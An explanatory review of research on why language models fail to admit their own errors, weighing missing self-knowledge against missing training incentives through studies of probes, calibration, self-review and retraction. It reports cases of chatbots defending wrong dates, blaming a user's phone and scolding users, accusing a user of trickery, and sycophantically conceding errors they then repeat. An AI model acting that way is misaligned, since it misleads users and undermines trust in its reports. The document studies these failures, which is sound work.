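# Why language models fail to admit their errors: missing self-knowledge or missing training incentives

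## What it means to fail to admit an error, and how the two explanations differ

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment using patterns learned from an enormous body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which carry out longer jobs such as writing and testing software. All of them make mistakes and quite often leave them uncorrected, and they may defend a wrong answer when somebody objects.

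Researchers have proposed two explanations for why language models fail to admit their errors. The first is missing self-knowledge, in which the model has no usable internal sign that it made an error. The second is a missing incentive, in which the sign exists but training never taught the model to mention its errors or rewarded it for doing so. The first problem requires better knowledge or an outside check, while the second requires different training examples and rewards.

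An admission is any statement by a model that something it said or did was wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies a narrower case, retraction, in which the model admits the error unprompted, straight after the wrong answer, whether or not it then gives a right one.

In a well-known failure to admit an error, in February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot said the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, and added, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user pointed to the calendar on a phone, the chatbot suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or had the wrong settings, and began to scold the user. Yet the same chatbot gave the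 correct date when asked directly, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*.

So the correct year was available to the chatbot in its own message a few lines earlier. We can't tell from the exchange why it kept defending 2022. The model may never have compared the two dates, or it may have noticed the conflict and continued anyway.

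### The four steps of an admission

Four things must happen for a model to admit an error. The relevant fact must be stored in the model or present in its context. The model must consult that fact while it answers or when it reviews the answer. It must then detect that the fact conflicts with what it has written, and state the conflict in words.

When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, the model would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that its training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised. The error came from the model's stored knowledge, and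 until it could search, its only evidence against that knowledge was what Karpathy gave it in the conversation, so no amount of training in candour would have produced the right year.

Consultation is harder to picture because people tend to assume that anyone who has a fact will use it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between recall and recognition from memory research. Producing an answer resembles recall, while judging a finished answer resembles recognition, and someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a proposed name is wrong. The two processes may draw on a language model's stored knowledge in different ways. A model can therefore give a wrong answer that it would have rejected if something had prompted it to check.

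A model can also detect an error without reporting it. The philosopher Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, separates three kinds of information: what a system contains, meaning what an outside examiner could recover; what it uses when it keeps or abandons a conclusion; and what is available when it assesses its own reasoning. The three seem to coincide in people, but Agolli argues that they can differ in current models, so a model might contain a warning sign that is never available when it assesses itself.

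To report an error, a model must first reach a point in the text where an admission could begin, and then make the admission. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied both steps in small models they trained on arithmetic puzzles. After a failed attempt, the models nearly always reached such a point (the median probability was 0.952), but how often they then admitted the error varied widely. Feng and colleagues note that a silent model may have missed its error or may have recognised it without expressing it, and that their measurement cannot distinguish between the two.

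Language models sometimes make an error and retract it in the same reply. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did this in January 2026, when asked whether 2027 was next year. Both first answered no, then corrected themselves. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, made the same mistake and did not correct it.

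The missing self-knowledge explanation places the failure in storage, consultation or detection, while the missing incentive explanation places it in reporting. The two overlap because training also affects whether a model checks its answer at all and how well it judges what it finds. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe their own general behaviour, argues that nothing in training selects for an accurate picture of oneself. The study is about self-description rather than errors, but the same reasoning applies to errors. A model may lack self-knowledge because no stage of its training required it.

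### What training teaches about mistakes

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model acquires most of what it can state about the world at this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses supplied by developers. In preference training, people or other models judge which of two responses is better, and the model learns to produce responses more like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs and makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from such preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers rely heavily on automatic checks when they build reasoning models, which write out long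 reasoning before they answer.

A model can go through training and hardly ever see a speaker correct itself. Tsui (2025) argues in *Self-Correction Bench* that human demonstrations and preferences strongly favour polished responses over ones that make mistakes and recover, and that data written by other models have the same bias. Tsui sees reinforcement learning on checked outcomes as a partial remedy, since a response that makes a mistake and recovers can still reach the right answer. This remedy doesn't cover responses that never reach the right answer. In the setting that Feng and colleagues studied, a failed attempt with an honest admission earned no more reward than one without.

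A model can fail to admit a mistake without knowingly hiding the truth, although writers often imply otherwise by saying that it refuses to. Feng and colleagues started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which supervised fine-tuning had already taught to report failures. They then applied reinforcement learning that scored only whether the model solved the puzzle. Across 20 training runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles, but the share of its failures that it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

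A further experiment held the data and the random seed fixed and changed only how the hardware divided the calculations, which alters the rounding of very small decimals. Across six such arrangements, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a single arrangement gave the same result all five times.

A stock phrase unrelated to honesty behaved in much the same way. When the training examples contained "Thanks for the question" but no rule for when to use it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across repeated training runs. When an explicit marker in the prompt called for the phrase, all 20 models followed the rule halfway through training and 19 still did at the end. This suggests that admitting failure is a habit that drifts unless training specifies when to do it. However, these are small models doing toy arithmetic, and in the larger models that Feng and colleagues tried, puzzle-solving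 varied more too. The experiment does not rule out that some models conceal their failures, but it shows that a model can stop admitting them for reasons as trivial as rounding, so silence alone is poor evidence of a motive.

### One wrong answer under four tests

Suppose a user asks for a novel by Charlotte Brontë, and a model answers "*Wuthering Heights*", which Emily Brontë wrote, and stops. Four kinds of test can help explain why the model didn't correct its answer.

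A model's stored knowledge is what it can state correctly when someone asks directly in a separate conversation. For example, an experimenter can open a new conversation and ask who wrote *Wuthering Heights*. If the model answers Charlotte Brontë, it lacks the fact, and no further explanation is needed. If it answers Emily, the fact is part of its stored knowledge. This rules out ignorance but little else, because the model can still fail to consult the fact, detect the error or report it. Yang and Jia built their experiments on wrong answers for which the model had passed this check.

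A more demanding version shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. If only an incentive was missing, the model should now mark *Wuthering Heights* as wrong, since it has been asked to judge the answer. If self-knowledge was missing, it should often approve the answer. Kumaran and colleagues put this question to Google's Gemma 3 27B about its answers to several thousand trivia questions. The model approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The second figure seems to point to missing self-knowledge, but some of those wrong answers must concern facts the model never had, and the 68% includes them along with the rest.

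The experimenter can also ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100%. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often the model is right. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Kumaran and colleagues measured an error of 0.13 for Gemma's stated confidence and 0.20 for the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answers.

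Good calibration does not guarantee error detection, the ability to tell one's wrong answers from one's right ones. Gemma answered about 75% of the questions correctly. If it had given its confidence as 75% every time, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated but unable to pick out a single mistake. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gemma's stated confidence scored 0.74. In the Brontë case, a model that lacks self-knowledge should be as sure of *Wuthering Heights* as it would have been of *Jane Eyre*, which Charlotte did write. If the problem is a missing incentive instead, the model should give a lower figure for *Wuthering Heights* when asked for its confidence.

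**Probing the activations.** As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property, such as truth, from those numbers. Yang and Jia trained their probes on 2,400 examples from three sets of general-knowledge questions, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones. They then applied the probes to the model's activations just after it gave an answer of its own. They interpret the result as the model's momentary belief, meaning its internal assessment of an answer while producing it, which may differ from its stored knowledge. If self-knowledge is missing, the probe should output "true" just after *Wuthering Heights*, even in a model that would name Emily in another conversation. If the incentive is missing, the probe should output "false" even though the model doesn't admit the error in its text.

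A probe can detect information that the model doesn't express. Agolli cites a comparison by Orgad and colleagues in which, for one model on one set of questions, probes separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.85, against 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. But a probe may also detect something other than what the experimenter is looking for. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a false intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and tested small models from two families. Their probes distinguished chains with planted errors from clean ones almost perfectly, with AUROC above 0.98, but did little better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would lead the model to a wrong final answer. Finding a signal that something in the text is wrong therefore doesn't establish that the model has a signal that its own answer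 is wrong.

A probe may detect information that the model never uses. Researchers test for this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. Yang and Jia subtracted the average activation for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones and called the difference *v*. They then replaced the activation *h* at the end of an answer with *h* + α*v* to push the model towards treating the answer as right, or with *h* − α*v* to push it towards treating the answer as wrong, where α sets the strength of the push. If a push towards "wrong" makes the model take back *Wuthering Heights*, then its momentary belief helps to control retraction, and a mistaken belief would be enough to explain why it hadn't admitted the error. If the model instead lacks an incentive to admit errors, it already believes the answer is wrong, so a further push should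 have much less effect.

A chat reaches the model as one long text, with markers that show which turns belong to the user and which to the model. An experimenter can therefore move an error, such as "Charlotte Brontë wrote *Wuthering Heights*", from the model's turn to the user's without changing anything else. A model that does not know who wrote the book should miss the error in both places. If it corrects the user but not itself, it has the knowledge to correct its own error but does not do so, which Tsui calls an activation failure.

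The missing-incentive account predicts this gap, since training examples often show assistants correcting users but rarely show them correcting themselves. The missing-self-knowledge account can also explain it, because the model may not recheck text in its own turn and so may have no detected error to report. A gap between the two placements rules out missing stored knowledge as the cause, but the failure could still occur at any of the three later steps.

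**Rewarding admission.** Finally, developers can train the model on examples of retraction or reward it for retracting. If only the incentive was missing, a modest amount of this training should be enough for the model to start retracting the wrong answer, *Wuthering Heights*, while keeping the right one, *Jane Eyre*. It should do the same with authors that weren't in the training. If the model cannot tell the two answers apart, it can earn more reward only by retracting more often in general, so it will take back *Jane Eyre* as well. The test is of little use unless the experimenter counts retractions of right answers as well as wrong ones.

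If a model admits more errors after training, it may have become better at detecting them, more willing to report them, or both. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned a model to retract, its probe readings followed the facts more closely than before, which suggests that the training improved detection as well as willingness to report. Agolli, by contrast, warns that training that rewards agreement between a model's conclusions and its judgements of them can produce that agreement by making either one worse.

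An apology is the weakest evidence that a model has recognised an error. Models admit to errors they never made, usually because a user objected, and they can apologise for a real error without understanding it. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes Gemini calling dates in 2025 "far in the future". When the user asked what day it thought it was, Gemini replied that the user was absolutely right and that this had been "a complete error on my part". It then repeated the error by saying that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

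## Models asked to grade and revise their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models could grade their own work. They used models of four sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Nearly all their tests used models that had only been pretrained, so the grades reflect what a model learns from predicting text.

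The researchers use a measure called P(True) to capture a model's opinion of an answer. The model first answers a question, choosing each word at random in proportion to its probability. The researchers then show it the question and the proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A).

The models did well on answers that people had written. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. It was also well calibrated when judging single answers as true or false, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. It was worse at judging its own answers. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty graded examples to the prompt made the model reasonably calibrated but helped it much less in separating right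 answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to the border of what it rates as plausible. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at grading answers from smaller models.

The grades were still useful, because answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them improved its grading of short answers, but helped less with computer programs and worked maths solutions.

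P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate of whether it can answer a question correctly, made without needing a proposed answer to grade. For each trivia question, the researchers drew 30 answers from the model and checked them. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained an extra output on the model to predict these labels from the question alone. Its predictions on new trivia questions were well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.864. The version trained only on trivia also worked on arithmetic (0.928), but much less well on Python programming (0.687), maths word problems (0.624) and story completion (0.606), and its calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

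A model could score well on P(IK) by learning which questions are generally hard. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small, so P(IK) may mostly measure general difficulty.

They also briefly tested a model with preference training. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities fixed most of the problem. Preference training seems to have exaggerated this model's confidence without destroying its information about which answers were likely to be right.

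### Reviewing an answer and trying again

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a chat model revises its answer without outside feedback, tools or an answer key. The model first answered a question. A second prompt asked it to review the answer and report any problems, and a third repeated the question with the review still visible. The researchers allowed up to two rounds of review and revision. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory).

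The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
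| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the answer key, no model was more accurate after review than it was on its first answers. But some of the losses are small, and every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per dataset (100 for HotpotQA). GPT-4-Turbo ended with three fewer correct answers on GSM8K. The evidence that review lowers accuracy is strong for Llama-2 and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, but weak for the GPT-4 models. Rewording the review prompt changed the size of the losses but never produced a gain.

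The last column shows why earlier researchers reported large improvements. In two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, revision stopped once the model's answer matched the answer key. Only wrong answers were revised, so accuracy could not fall. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing would improve the score under this rule. GPT-3.5 ended at 89.7% on CommonSenseQA with the key and 41.8% without it.

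Another method, Self-Refine, improved answers partly because the initial prompt was poor. In a task where the model had to write text containing given concepts, the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the initial prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the initial prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Voting among several answers worked much better than review. On GSM8K, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer and 88.2% when the researchers took the most common of nine. Its mistakes varied more between attempts than its right answers did, so comparing attempts gave information about which answers were wrong. A model reviewing a single answer doesn't have that information. This fits the benefit Kadavath and colleagues saw from showing a model several of its attempts.

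### How a useful review can lower accuracy

The encouraging results for P(True) are compatible with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that models cannot properly judge their own reasoning, though the two seem to conflict. Some made-up numbers show how both can hold.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. On review, it flags 6 of its 10 wrong answers and 9 of its 90 right ones. It is therefore six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, which gives an AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the 0.74 that Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma's stated confidence. If a user discarded the 15 flagged answers, 81 of the remaining 85 would be right, or 95%. If the model instead revised the flagged answers, fixing 3 of the 6 wrong ones and spoiling 5 of the 9 right ones, it would have 90 + 3 − 5 = 88 right answers, two fewer than before the revision.

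Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give the general formula. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *w* the share of wrong answers the model flags, *c* the share of right answers it flags, *r* the share of flagged wrong answers it repairs and *d* the share of flagged right answers it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *w* × *r* − *a* × *c* × *d*

In the illustration, the change in accuracy is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.56, or about −0.02. Revision breaks even when *w*/*c* reaches *ad*/((1 − *a*)*r*), which is 10 here, but the model's ratio is 6. If the model had started with 50 right answers out of 100 and kept the same rates, revision would have raised its score to about 62.

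Kadavath and colleagues used models' grades of their own answers only to sort those answers, whereas Huang and colleagues had models rewrite their answers, which can make a right answer wrong. A fall in accuracy after review is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge, especially when most of its first answers were right. But a high starting score doesn't explain the result for Llama-2, whose accuracy on GSM8K began at 62% and fell by 25 points. Either its reviews did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, or it made most of the right answers it reconsidered wrong.

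### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Revision can also fail because the model finds its mistake but can't fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing mistakes separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. Five models then had to name that step or report no mistake.

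GPT-4 was best at finding the mistakes, with 52.9% accuracy. Human annotators with no special expertise had agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. Asking the models to check each step separately caught more mistakes but also produced more false alarms, probably because each check was another chance to flag a correct step. When Tyen and colleagues gave the models the true location of the mistake, the models corrected many wrong solutions and spoiled few right ones. They concluded that finding mistakes was the main obstacle. However, only PaLM 2 was judging its own work, so the result is mostly about finding mistakes in general.

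Reasoning models seem to have improved on this. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) gives the same test to several of them and concludes that they have an emerging ability to identify their own errors. But PaLM 2 wrote the solutions in that test, so the result supports only a claim about finding errors in another model's work.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, January 2026) split self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting errors, and tested models on their own solutions to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, DeepSeek's chat model 57%, and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. The highest and lowest rates both come from old models. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is older.

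Detecting errors and repairing them were only weakly related. Haiku repaired 29% of its wrong solutions, nearly three times as many as it had recognised as wrong, while GPT-3.5 repaired 27%. A model that solves a problem again can reach the right answer without detecting that its first one was wrong. So a corrected answer does not by itself show that the model detected an error, let alone admitted it.

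Li also asked each model where its mistake was and gave its answer back to it as a hint. The hints lowered the repair rate from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Haiku. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, too few to tell whether the hints helped or hurt. These results don't conflict with those of Tyen and colleagues, whose hints were correct. A model that points to the wrong step may do worse than one that starts over.

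Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5, which scored 82%, and Haiku, which scored 10%, may differ in their ability to spot their own errors or only in how readily they call a solution wrong. Li's highest repair rates, 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Haiku after up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, have a similar weakness, since the test included no right answers that the models could have changed to wrong ones.

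### A signal at the end of the answer

An experimenter also needs to know how often a model rejects its own correct answers to distinguish good judgement from a habit of approving. Kumaran and colleagues measured this in April 2026. They tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, each in three stages. First, the model gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A new prompt then showed it the answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. A final prompt showed it that verdict and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

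Psychologists summarise a pair of approval rates like Gemma's (98% for right answers, 68% for wrong ones) with a measure called *d′*. They convert each percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first, so a model that can't tell right from wrong scores zero. Gemma scored 1.67, which is well above chance. A companion measure of bias, where zero is neutral and negative values mean a tendency to approve, came out at −1.34. So Gemma let most of its errors through partly because its threshold for approval was very low, though the answers it did reject were usually wrong.

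The researchers also showed Gemma wrong answers that it hadn't written. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o supplied a plausible wrong answer, an obviously wrong one on the same topic, and one from an unrelated field. On these questions Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the obvious ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Gemma's own wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o's cover all the questions, including the many that Gemma could answer. A wrong answer is easy to reject when the model knows the right one, so the gap doesn't by itself show that Gemma is more lenient towards its own work.

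Some of a model's evaluation of its answer happens before it is asked to check. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations at the line break just after its answer, before the model had read the request to check. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 which ones Gemma would later reject. Stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer's words together reached 0.715. Because the probe predicts Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer is true, the result shows when the verdict forms but doesn't measure its accuracy.

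The model can also use this signal. When the researchers scrambled the answer inside the model, its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones nearly vanished. Restoring only the original activations at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the signal only from the line break had no effect, because the last word of the answer carried much of the same information.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on its second attempt. The first prompt forbade reasoning, but the second answers often contained some, so the model may have improved by reasoning more as well as by noticing errors.

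Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved. In both groups, about a third of the changed answers were right. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53. The probe reached 0.614 on the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, and a similar probe reached 0.679 in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The activations therefore hold a little information about whether a change will succeed that the models don't express. The evidence that activations can be used to detect errors is stronger. At least on trivia, these models have a usable internal signal of many of their errors, yet they still approve most of their wrong answers.

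### Gains and losses from formatting

All these before-and-after comparisons depend on a program that finds the final answer in the model's text. The program marks a response wrong if the model reaches its length limit before answering or writes the answer in an unexpected format. A revision can therefore appear to fix a mistake when it only restates the same answer in a format the program can read, or appear to spoil a correct answer when the text was only cut off.

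Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters, mostly in models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. They split each change in accuracy into the part from questions where both the original and revised answers were readable and the part from questions where the answer became readable or unreadable. When the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was asked to review its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, its accuracy rose by 14.5 percentage points, but only 0.7 points came from questions where both answers were readable.

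Formatting problems can also lower scores. With prompts that tended to cut answers short, the 2-billion-parameter version lost 21.3 points on GSM8K after review, and unreadable answers accounted for 12.3 of them. With better prompts and more room to answer, the loss shrank to 1.7 points. On MMLU, the same changes turned a loss of 5.3 points into a gain of 8.

Review may change an answer as well as make it readable, so this split doesn't prove that the model had the right answer all along. Chen and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they added "Therefore, my final answer is" to unreadable first answers and had the model complete the sentence. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 then gave the right answer 63.5% of the time, against 19.2% when it went through the full review. In the second, they kept the model's existing reasoning and forced the model to end with a valid answer.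 That removed more than half of the apparent effect of review in each of the eight tests where unreadable answers were common, and 71% in the median test. The 9-billion-parameter model's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, so making answers readable doesn't explain the whole gain.

They also tried a published method that tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise update it. The method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in the original study. It slightly lowered the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, partly because the method marks the final answer with a pair of hash signs, which Qwen often uses for headings.

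Excluding the effects of formatting, the models with at least 4 billion parameters rarely changed their answers to maths and multiple-choice questions. The two smallest models changed theirs more often, usually for the worse. On trivia, however, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3 points from real changes of answer and the 9-billion-parameter model gained less than one, which makes it more plausible that part of Gemma's improvement on trivia was real. Formatting effects also dominated in two much larger models, but this evidence is weaker because between 22% and 49% of those models' first answers were unreadable.

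Chen and colleagues came up with the split after seeing their early results, and they don't show that formatting caused the losses Huang and colleagues found in 2023. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 part of that experiment to find out, because OpenAI withdrew that version of the model in September 2024. A gain or loss after review is a poor measure of self-knowledge unless the experimenter also reports how many answers were readable.

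### Choices instead of verdicts

Human writing contains many expressions of doubt, so a model trained on it may produce a convincing statement of uncertainty without using any information about itself. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids relying on such statements by adapting a method from research on animals, which can't describe their doubts but can decline a difficult trial. He tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions.

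In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model has a simulated teammate. It gets the teammate's results on 50 practice questions and then, for each new question, decides whether to answer or hand the question over. The team's aim is to get as many right answers as possible. A model that can detect when it's likely to be wrong should hand over those questions and answer the rest. Ackerman had already given each model the same questions without a teammate, so he knew which ones it got right.

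Some questions look hard to anyone, and a model could delegate those without any self-knowledge. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the length of the question and other visible signs of difficulty. For some models he also controlled for their own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these adjustments, the correlation between getting a question right alone and choosing to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3 for any model on any set of questions. A correlation of 0.3 explains about 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation. Many models scored above chance, but few did so on all four sets of questions.

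Whether a model answers correctly is a crude measure of what it can detect about its own knowledge, since a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Ackerman also measured entropy, which is how widely each model spread its probability over the answer options. The correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so entropy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that model's decisions. The models therefore act on some internal sign of uncertainty, but only to a limited extent. Newer models generally did better, and his sample stops in August 2025, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

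Some models hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman suggests that habits from post-training may be responsible. A model with such a habit would score badly in this game no matter how well it could sense its own errors, so missing self-knowledge can't fully explain a low correlation.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. He gives the model a question it has already answered, but doesn't show it that answer. He then tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said. Answers also vary with the wording of a prompt, so he compares the result with a neutral version that says the earlier response "was lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again.

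Many of the newer models changed their answers more often in the real game than in the neutral version, though the effect was modest. Some may have done so by answering more randomly. In results Ackerman (2026) presented at ICLR under the same title, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both sets of questions in a way that no simpler strategy could explain. All three come from OpenAI, and other models of similar ability did not match them. Ackerman takes this as a sign that post-training affects how well a model can anticipate its own answers, as well as what it is willing to say about them.

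## Wrong names that the model could have known were wrong

A model that approves its own wrong answer to a trivia question may never have learned the right one. Yang and Jia ruled this out by testing models only on wrong answers that the same models could contradict in a separate conversation.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for a politician born in New York City and the model answers "Hillary Clinton". Clinton was born in Chicago, and when someone asks the model directly where she was born, it gives an answer that rules her out. The model could therefore retract the name right after writing it, but it usually doesn't.

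### Collecting errors that a model could catch

Yang and Jia used two sets of questions that models often get wrong. In the first, Wikidata, the model must name a person with a given profession who was born in a given city. In the second, Celebrity, it is given a parent, such as Joe Jackson, and must name a child. Models have more trouble naming the child than the parent. They answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" more easily than "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", although both questions concern the same fact.

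For each question, the researchers sampled answers from a model and then asked it verification questions about each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies conflicted with the original request. They kept a right answer only if the model got every verification question right. Because the models produced too few right answers, the researchers added some from the answer key. They then put each name at the start of the model's turn in a chat and let the model continue.

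The researchers, not the model, compared Clinton's birthplace with the request. So the verification questions show that the model has the facts it needs for a correction, but not that it would reject Clinton if asked whether she fitted the request.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each continuation and decided whether it contained a retraction. Its decisions matched human ones on 77 of 80 examples. The standard was generous, since a reply only had to mention something that conflicted with the request. In one example from the model's instructions, a user wants a football manager born in Sydney, and the reply is "Guus Hiddink, born in Melbourne, Australia (near Sydney, Australia)". This counts as a retraction, although the reply never calls the answer wrong and Hiddink is in fact Dutch.

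Two measures summarise the results:

recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers

precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted

Low recall means the model fails to retract most of its wrong answers, and low precision means many of the answers it does retract were right.

| Model | Questions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikidata | 25.8% | 90.1% |
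| Llama 3.1 8B | Celebrity | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wikidata | 11.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Celebrity | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Wikidata | 13.2% | 98.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Celebrity | 1.5% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Wikidata | 53.0% | 91.3% |

The three smaller models retracted at best about a quarter of their wrong answers, and Olmo retracted as few as 15 out of 1,000 (1.5%). Precision was high, meaning that most of the retracted answers were in fact wrong. But the Celebrity precision figures for Qwen and Olmo mean little, because those test sets contained 1,000 wrong answers and only 142 and 209 right ones, so even random retractions would have been mostly correct. The 70-billion-parameter Llama retracted twice as large a share of its wrong answers as the smaller Llama, but still failed to retract nearly half of them.

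### Mistaken belief or silence

Yang and Jia considered two hypotheses. One is that the model believes at that moment that Clinton is a correct answer, whatever it would say about her birthplace in another context. The other is that it recognizes the answer is wrong but doesn't say so. These correspond closely to missing self-knowledge and a missing incentive.

To choose between the hypotheses, the researchers used their general-knowledge probes, one for each layer of the model. The probes' outputs were poor at separating right names from wrong ones but much better at predicting which names the model would later retract. In Llama 8B, this predictive power appeared in the middle layers. Yang and Jia conclude that the first hypothesis is correct, because the model's momentary belief often contradicts its stored knowledge and the model acts on the momentary belief.

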